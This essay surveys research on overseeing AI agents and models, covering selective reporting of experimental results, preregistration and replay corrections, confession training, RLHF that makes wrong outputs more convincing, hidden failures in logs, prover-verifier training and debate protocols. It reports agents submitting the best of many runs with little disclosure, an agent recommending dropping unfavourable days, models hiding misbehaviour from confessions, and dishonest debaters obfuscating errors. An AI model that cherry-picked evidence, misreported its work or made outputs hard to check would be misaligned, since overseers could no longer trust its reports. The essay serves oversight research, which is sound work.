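The outcome depends on the task as well as the model. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose by significance, saying that picking the most significant of about 30 results would overstate the evidence. The researchers found no sign that it had selected its result that way. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data made little difference.

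*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two earlier systems that carry out machine-learning research. Each system has a component that chooses which experiment to pursue or report. The component should use performance on training and validation data, because choosing by test results makes those results look better than they are. The researchers gave each component five experiments ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the components chose the best and worst experiments by training and validation performance, in 200 trials of each kind.

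| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0% | 49% |

The same researchers found no deliberate misuse of metrics. When the systems could report either of two equally valid measures, their choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed them, not on which made the results look better.

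Agents can also choose among repeated runs of the same experiment. Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It tests whether agents can discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond fabrication* that agents in this test did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they knew. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. If ten identical runs differ only by chance, the best will beat their average by about 1.5 standard deviations.

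An agent's assigned opinion can also affect which result it reports, though perhaps not in the newest models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposing views tended to report opposing results from the same data, even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect on the immigration question with the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna is also the model that reported a significant result in 98% of the simulated trials, so an agent may ignore an assigned opinion and still respond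 to a request for a compelling finding.

People can openly ask an AI to select favourable evidence. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any week in which the new version did significantly better, or a reason to exclude an inconvenient date. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days.

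AI agents don't always select the evidence that favours their claims. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the full logs and code from two AI-run research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 people asked had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick, but the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

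### Registering the runs and keeping the logs

An overseer can make sure she knows what evidence exists by having the agent register its experiments before it sees any results. If the agent registers 20 and reports one, she can count the other 19 as failures. She can also require a significance level of 0.25%, one twentieth of the usual 5%, which keeps the chance of any false finding among the 20 below 5%.

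The registration has to cover more than the hypothesis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about experiments on AI agents, lists choices that let researchers select results, including the number of runs, the metric, the rules for excluding data and how failed responses are handled. If an agent registers 20 runs but may repeat any that fail, it can still produce 20 successes.

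Registration also prevents the agent from following up on surprises, which is much of why the agent is useful. The A/B testing agent's team lets people look anywhere when debugging, but says launch decisions should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration chosen before the experiment. The team audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods.

An agent could still run its experiments first and register only the successful ones afterwards, unless the system logs every run automatically. To measure how much logs help, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah asked a language model to find papers whose results had been selected after the fact. Given only the paper, the model caught 32% of these cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the other papers. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Even then, if one paper in ten had this problem, only about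 22% of the model's flags would be correct.

A complete log is useful only if the overseer can connect each claim to the right entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers in papers by AI agents back to the agents' files. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. The researchers' program instead looks for the entry that matches the text around the number. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. However, it approved only about a quarter of the numbers they had labelled, and most of the rest were traceable too. Treating every unapproved number as false would therefore punish many honest reports, just as giving no reward for silence punishes an AI that has no evidence.

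### Replaying the agent

When an agent has already explored the data freely, an overseer can measure the selection by running it again, which she can't do with a human researcher. The method that Gunsilius and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value p, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.
2. The overseer draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. She separates the subsets that give a p-value of p or less from those that give a higher one.
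3. She resets the agent, gives it each subset with the original instructions, and records whether it chooses the same analysis again.
4. If it does so with frequency a on the favourable subsets and b on the others, the corrected p-value is pa/[pa + (1 − p)b].

If the results don't affect the agent's choice, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna repeated its analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others. This difference raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, it almost never repeated its analysis on an unfavourable subset. The correction cut false findings from 98% to 5.1%. It also allowed for the limited number of reruns, but used 640 of them for each analysis.

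Registration is still better where possible. When the employment programme had a modest real effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the replay method. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. Replay also can't correct for a person who keeps changing the agent's instructions until she likes the results.

Miao and colleagues instead run many agents on the same data and measure how extreme the reported result is among all the analyses the agents try. This is affordable, at about $1.68 per analysis, but it doesn't measure whether the result influenced the agent's choice of analysis. In Gunsilius and colleagues' test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna's result was unremarkable among 811 analyses, yet replay showed that the agent was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it came out at least as significant as the reported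 result.

### A proof, a probability or silence

An overseer could also restrict the form of claims, rewarding only those that come with a proof she can check or a probability backed by evidence. Otherwise, the AI could say that it doesn't know, without penalty. She wouldn't reward a probability where a proof is feasible, so that the AI couldn't hedge about something it could settle. She would enforce these rules with random audits and a penalty large enough to outweigh both the gain from a false claim and the effort saved by not preparing a proof.

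This removes the reward for unsupported confident statements, as did the rule in the trading experiment that rejected borderline proposals without checkable claims. But an AI can reword its claims to suit the rule, by combining several into one unit of proof or stating them so abstractly that the proof is trivial. It can also add a plausible story that nobody can verify to a probability.

The rule doesn't stop selection either. An agent can prove that one experiment gave a significant result, because anyone can rerun the code. The overseer would learn more by asking for the probability that the treatment works. An agent that has seen all 20 results believes this probability is almost zero. If the overseer repeats the experiment on a large enough scale to settle the question and applies the Brier score, an honest report earns nearly 1 point. Reporting the 94% that the single result seems to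 justify would earn about 0.12. The overseer can then use the agent's probability to learn what the selected evidence leaves out, provided that the overseer settles such questions often enough and chooses them without regard to the answer.

### Rewarding a separate confession

The agent usually knows what it left out, so the overseer could ask, but the agent may lose the reward for its main answer if it admits an omission. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the answer. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A second model judges the confession only for honesty, and its verdict doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and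 also gets the full reward for the confession.

This sets the gain g from a successful lie to zero in the deterrence condition for random checks, q(g + L) ≥ g. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the judge always accepts true confessions and catches only 5% of false ones, hiding a fault earns 0.95 on average and admitting it earns 1, so no further penalty is needed. But if the judge also rejects 10% of true confessions, perhaps because it can't find the fault the model describes, admitting a fault earns only 0.9 on average, less than hiding it. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the judge.

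They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke false statements, broken instructions, scheming and reward hacking. The model often confessed when it misbehaved, and training modestly improved its honesty. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which it behaved well, so the share of its misbehaviour that it hid was higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour.

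Confessions have to stay separate from the reward for the model's answers. If a developer later uses them to decide which answers to penalise in training, admitting a fault will once again reduce the model's reward. The developer can safely use confessions to warn users or send answers for review, as long as this doesn't affect the model's reward.

A model can confess only what it recognises as a fault. While analysing the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was trying further outcomes to check breadth, not because of the results. It then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. An honest confession based on that note would have omitted this selection, which replay detected.

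## Making outputs hard to check

An overseer who checks a randomly chosen claim, with access to every log and line of code, may still reach the wrong verdict because the AI's work is tangled or its explanation is persuasive. Random spot checks don't prevent this, because the AI influences her judgment after the claim is chosen. Complete disclosure doesn't help if she can't follow what she reads.

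### Two ways to look better

Suppose a reviewer takes one point off a program's score for each fault she finds. The program has ten faults, and she has a 50% chance of finding each. The table compares two ways the AI could lose fewer points.

| Change to the program | Faults | Chance of finding each | Points lost on average | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Fix four faults | 6 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
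| Make the code harder to follow | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

Both changes gain two points, but the second leaves more than twice as many faults in the program. The reward depends only on the number of faults multiplied by the chance of finding each, so training reinforces whichever change the model produces more often. Fixing four faults means solving four problems, while writing confusing code may take no skill. If so, training will tend to reinforce confusing code first, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

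Harsher penalties are a weak defence, because they have to grow as the overseer recognises fewer of the lies she checks. If she checks one claim in ten, and the AI's work is so obscure that she recognises only a tenth of the lies she checks, the penalty must be 99 times the gain from lying to deter it.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem either, because it rewards the AI for predicting her verdict. Suppose she accepts every true claim and half of the false ones. If the AI believes a claim is true with probability 0.7, it should expect her to accept the claim with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so it does best by reporting 0.85. Its expected Brier score (where higher is better) is then 0.87, compared with 0.79 if she made no mistakes, so the AI gains by making its claims harder to check.

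### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second one rates highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of what the AI did.

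In this model, a rater sees some of the events, forms a belief about the rest and judges the AI's behaviour by the value she expects it to have. Training therefore maximises this apparent value instead of the real value. The rater's *overestimation error* is how far the apparent value exceeds the real one, and her *underestimation error* is how far it falls short.

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the behaviour that is actually best. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better than it would under that behaviour, and the rater's average overestimation error is higher. In *overjustification*, the AI actually does worse, and the rater's average underestimation error is lower. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

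They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training settles on behaviour that isn't the best and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the rater. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to her. On average, apparent value equals real value plus overestimation error minus underestimation error. If the AI looks better but does worse, the overestimation error must have risen, the underestimation error must have fallen, or both.

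In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a program worth another 10. It loses 5 points if the attempt fails. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can keep failures out of it. Suppose the assistant loses 6 points for a hidden failure, because the rater dislikes concealment. If the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried the program and hid a failure. The table shows one case where she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely and another where she thinks it is 90% likely.

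| After installing the driver, the assistant | Real value (50% chance of success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | Real value (10% chance of success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries and shows any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try the installation and show any failure. Training instead favours hiding failures, which is called deceptive inflation, because the rater may then think the assistant never tried. A more suspicious rater would remove this incentive, but here she would need to think the probability of a hidden failure was more than five sixths.

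In the second case, she is suspicious enough, but the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. Stopping looks like a hidden failure, so training favours overjustification, in which the assistant attempts the installation even though it will probably fail where she can see it. Treating silence with suspicion discourages an AI from withholding evidence, but it can also lead the AI to do harmful work just to leave a record of it.

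As a partial remedy, Lang and colleagues tried inferring the rater's preferences from her choices in a way that accounts for what she saw. In four tests based on their examples, standard training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted method found it in three. It failed in the first case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant is set to hide failures, so the developer can't tell from the rater's choices whether she minds that setting. The method also requires the developer to know what the rater believes when she sees each log. Recording failures automatically would avoid the problem in the installation example.

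### Models that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used models that are now several generations old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from a model of either general human preferences or human judgments of similar answers. The second model got a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

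The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and ten students to judge programs within ten minutes. The table's final column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
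| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Wrong programs became more complex and less modular, and the students approved more of them even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. For the questions, the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

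Later work cast doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could seldom have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the passages at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

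When the critics reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling during training. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that the code cut about a third of the programming prompts, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

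Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems cut long inputs short, and that withholding the passages imitated people who have no time to read them. That is a fair description of some human review, but withholding the passages makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. The experiment is evidence about a model that often can't know the answer and a judge who can't check it, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The critics accept that the incentive exists, and say that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

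### Tests that cover part of the task

The programming result also shows the risk of rewarding a program for passing an incomplete set of tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but the reward depended on only two. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

An overseer who can't run every test could pick two at random after the AI submits its program. Suppose there are 34 tests, and a program passes the two simplest but fails ten of the others. It always earns the full reward if the overseer uses only the two simplest tests, but it passes a random pair only 49% of the time. A program that fails just one test passes a random pair 94% of the time, so programs with rare faults still usually earn the full reward. Random selection also can't detect that a program violates a requirement no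 test covers.

Automatic checks can improve the part of a model's work that they cover while making the rest harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. A program could check every answer, so the model had no reason to hide errors. Its solutions still became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even though they ended in the right answer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models.

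More recent models have a similar problem. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's explanation. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mostly because raters missed more of their errors. Stronger models may simply make their errors on harder questions, which the measure adjusts for only roughly.

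They also followed single models through training, which gives better evidence about the effects of training. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they looked at wrong answers to mathematics problems that raters, which were also language models, had accepted before reading the explanation. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, its explanations led the raters to reject 72% of these wrong answers. After further training on human preferences, the figure fell to 60%. In a smaller study, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

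Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. Across 12 models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to help slightly less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so high accuracy doesn't always make reasoning less useful. This measure of helpfulness also predicted how well weaker models could verify mathematics and logic, but it was less reliable for questions that depend on facts, where a reader can follow every step of an argument and still not know whether its facts are true.

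### AI help for human fact-checkers

An overseer who can't check facts quickly could ask another AI for help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes among those people.

People did better than the AI where it was least certain. The researchers had the AI judge each sentence 50 times and used the share of judgments that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of human judges was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so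 the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then gave people different amounts of help with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the AI's judgments with majority votes from people who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

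Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI got right, but people did significantly worse on those it got wrong than they would have alone. This *over-reliance* cancelled out most of the benefit. The best kind of help also changed with practice. In a later round, people were right 82.7% of the time on their own. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

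The AI helper in this study had no reason to mislead anyone. If a developer rewarded the helper for persuading people to agree with its verdict, it would have the same incentive as the AI whose work those people were checking. Rewarding the helper for the accuracy of people's final judgments would be safer, but only on sentences where the developer can establish the truth.

### Rewarding checkability

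The overseer could instead reward the AI for work that a less capable checker can judge correctly. Kirchner and colleagues define such work by two properties. *Completeness* means that the AI's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution that a similar AI could produce, even if that AI is trying to fool the checker. Both matter, since a checker could accept every correct solution just by accepting everything.

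Their method, called *prover-verifier training*, repeats three steps:

1. Train a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether solutions are correct.
2. Train a larger model, the *prover*, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

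In the helpful role, the prover loses reward for a convincing wrong solution, so it can't gain by hiding errors. The sneaky role gives the verifier practice at finding subtle errors. The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, yet people benefited too. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they were about as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions.

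The method improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% with the method and 80% with rewards for correctness alone.

Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. They train one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the answer the same. On grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' prover was right 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't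 test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translated solution also need not describe how the solver found its answer. This matters if the overseer wants to know why the AI chose that answer, but not if she only wants to know whether it is right. Both methods need problems with known answers for training, and neither study shows that the solver would still write checkable solutions to questions nobody can yet answer.

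Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting an explanation in a different style, or with wording that better matched the model's confidence, didn't help raters catch errors. Explanations improved only when the rewrite used new information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same math problem or the results of an outside fact-check.

### Sources, proofs and unreadable work

For factual claims, the new information could be a source. The online essay *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that an AI answer with an exact quotation, name its author and let the reader open the original with the passage highlighted. The AI would also label any inferences, and a simpler AI would confirm that the quotation is accurate.

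This makes checking quicker, and the fact-checking study suggests that quotations mislead people less than an AI's reasoning does. But an exact quotation can still be one-sided, which is a form of selective disclosure. Some models in Wen and colleagues' experiment defended wrong answers with real passages taken out of context.

A formal proof goes further, because a program can check each step even if a person finds the proof confusing, so the AI gains nothing by making it hard to read. The overseer still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended, and an AI rewarded only for proofs could make that statement confusing instead.

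Where neither sources nor proofs are available, the overseer could give 0 points to work she can't judge. If readable work loses points when it is wrong, an AI that is unsure enough of its work does better by making it unreadable, which amounts to abstaining. This does no harm if the overseer discards the work, but offering 0 points for an honest "I don't know" would save them both some effort.

The rule works only if she notices that she can't judge the work. Most of the damage in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from wrong outputs that people believed they had checked. She can estimate what share of faults her reviewers miss by planting some of her own. If they find 30% of the planted faults and three real ones, the program probably had about ten real faults. Deducting points for the estimated total, instead of for the faults they found, would remove the advantage of confusing code in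 the first table. The program with four faults fixed would lose 3/0.5 = 6 points, and the confusing one would lose 3/0.3 = 10. This method, a form of inverse-probability weighting, assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, so it will underestimate the total if the AI's faults are subtler.

### The pull towards easy work

One objection to these rules is that they favour work that is easy to check over work that is valuable. Suppose an AI can write either a summary worth 1 to the overseer, which she can check, or an analysis worth 5, which she can't. If she gives no credit for uncheckable work, the AI will write the summary. A commenter raised a similar objection to the proposal to answer with quotations, pointing out that it suits facts someone has already written down, but not explanation, synthesis or original reasoning.

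The author agreed that such tasks are most of what people want from language models, but replied that the AI should still write the synthesis, then check it against the sources and display them beside it. This helps verify the facts in a synthesis, but leaves the reader to judge the reasoning that connects them.

Rewarding uncheckable work brings back the original problem. To make the analysis as attractive as a correct summary, the overseer would have to give 1 point for work she can't judge. The AI could then write an unreadable summary and get the same point with no risk that a check would find an error.

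She can avoid this by assigning the task herself. If she asks for the analysis, the AI can't switch to the summary, and giving no credit for unreadable work affects only how it does the analysis. She can also decide before seeing any work which tasks are too hard for ordinary review, and have specialists spend as long as they need on a random few of them. Their verdicts can determine the reward, each weighted by the chance of a check. This is expensive, and the reward is noisy if checks are rare, but the AI no longer gains anything by making its work harder for an ordinary reviewer to check. The method still fails for arguments too large for even a specialist to check in full.

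## Letting an opponent choose the claim to check

An overseer who can't follow an AI's work can let a second AI decide which part she should check. In a *debate*, the second AI acts as an opponent and looks for a mistake in the first AI's claim. The two argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to something small, which the overseer checks. The first AI no longer chooses what she checks, and making its work confusing helps it only if the opponent gets confused too.

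### One wrong entry among 1,024

Suppose an AI reports the wrong total for 1,024 invoices because it has misstated one of them. The overseer has time to check only one invoice. If she picks it at random, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. The false total would then be unprofitable only if the penalty were 1,023 times what the AI gains from it.

An opponent who has gone through the invoices can lead her to the error:

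1. The opponent asks the AI for the subtotals of the first 512 invoices and the last 512. The overseer confirms that they add up to the claimed total.
2. The total is wrong, so at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for the subtotals of its two halves.
3. They continue until one invoice is left, and the overseer compares the AI's figure with the invoice itself.

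Halving 1,024 invoices ten times leaves one, so the search takes ten steps and one check. A million invoices would take only 20 steps. The AI can shift the error from one subtotal to another but can't remove it, because two correct subtotals can't add up to a wrong total. The check always exposes the error, so the AI never keeps its gain and the overseer needs no further penalty. If the total is right, an honest AI can give correct subtotals throughout, and any path the opponent takes ends at a correct figure.

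In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate in ordinary language. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. If both agents play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers can be checked quickly once someone provides a solution.

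In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Each agent chose pixels that suited its case, but the other could respond with pixels of its own.

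### What the search assumes

The opponent must be able to find the error. In the invoice example, it can add up the first half of the remaining invoices at each step, but that means reading 1,023 invoices, about as much work as the AI did. If it has a 5% chance of picking the wrong half at each step, it reaches the error in about 60% of debates, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. If it can only guess, it reaches the error in one of every 1,024 debates on average, no better than a random check.

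The opponent must also have an incentive to expose the error. A developer can set the opponent's reward equal to the AI's loss, so that the two can't both increase their rewards by colluding. But an opponent that never encounters a false claim gets no reward for searching and may get worse at it, as an auditor in the inspection game does when cheating becomes rare. As with peer prediction, an opponent trained from the same model may also share the AI's mistakes.

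Finally, the claim must split into parts that the overseer can check. Sums split easily, but other work can too. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, the first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to a software library. The overseer then only has to look up what that version of the library does. A judgment that a design is elegant may not split into anything the overseer can look up.

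Even when a claim can be split into smaller ones, the checker's final check has to be right. Suppose she is checking the total of 1,024 invoices and misreads 1% of them. A random check then goes wrong 1% of the time, but an opponent who knows which ten or so invoices she misreads can pick one of them for her to check and make her reject a correct total.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that such an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no fix for it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that these experiments were small and used tricky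 questions, so they show that the problem can arise but give little evidence of how common it is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a very large number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding its factors. A dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can tell that at least one range does, but not which, so it has to guess at every step.

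The overseer can't solve this by changing who wins when the opponent fails to locate an error. If the AI wins, it has an incentive to obfuscate. If the opponent wins, it can defeat any long, honest argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the AI write out its argument in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Earlier theory had allowed the honest side unlimited computation too. The debates are "doubly efficient" because they limit the honest debater's work as well as the overseer's.

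In the general form of the halving search, the AI states where the computation stood at its midpoint, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. The overseer has to read every midpoint state, which is slow if the computation uses a lot of memory.

The version with *cross-examination* is shorter:

1. The AI writes down the result of every step.
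2. The opponent names a step that it says is wrong, and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The overseer reads only those results and checks that one step.

For the invoices, the AI would list the running total after each one. The opponent would point to the first wrong line, so the search would take one step instead of ten. The overseer would then check whether the previous total plus that invoice gives the new total.

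Cross-examination also lets the debaters and the overseer question separate copies of an AI that can't see the rest of the debate. A copy that doesn't know which step is in dispute can't adjust its answer to protect that step. With a language model, this only requires running it again without the earlier messages.

Many steps depend on human judgment, and people disagree. Suppose an AI reviews the research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. In the version for uncertain judgments, the debate goes through the steps in order:

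1. The AI states the probability that a person would say the study has a clear flaw, for example 0.75.
2. The AI and the opponent each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the debate continues with "yes" or "no". Neither side can control the result alone.
3. The opponent can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.
4. If it does, the overseer puts the question to many people. The AI wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 0.75, and the opponent wins otherwise.

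If nobody stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the overseer can make the verdict more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in those judgments, not on the length of the argument. If changing every judgment's probability by a small amount δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of judgments grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, the AI's probability must be accurate to within about 0.0017 when K is 1, and testing that takes about 20 million judgments for a single challenge. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of judgments grows, but a practical version would need a much looser tolerance.

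The full argument must also be short enough to write down, and a person must be able to check each step. In the prime number example, the AI would have to list an astronomical number of failed divisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions. They propose trusting the trained AI's output without asking people, unless the opponent objects. No one would then notice if the opponent had stopped looking for errors.

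### Estimating doubt instead of finding the error

The 2025 paper on obfuscation removes the need to write everything out. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The AI, called the *prover*, must then show that one of these estimates is wrong.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
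2. The prover splits the claim into parts and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on each other.
4. The overseer's program randomly draws which parts are true using these probabilities, works out what that implies for the whole claim and compares it with the earlier estimate. The prover gains if the estimate was off in the direction it predicted and loses if it was off in the other direction.
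5. The prover chooses one part, and they repeat the process with that part. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose an argument has ten parts that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator reports this uncertainty, which gives each part a 0.9 chance of being true. The prover picks a part and says that 0.9 is too low. If the overseer checks that part, the prover gains 0.1 when it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the error no longer helps.

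If all ten parts are true and the prover knows it, the same bet earns 0.1 every time. But with a thousand parts, it would earn only 0.001. A dishonest estimator could then cast doubt on a sound argument with almost no penalty.

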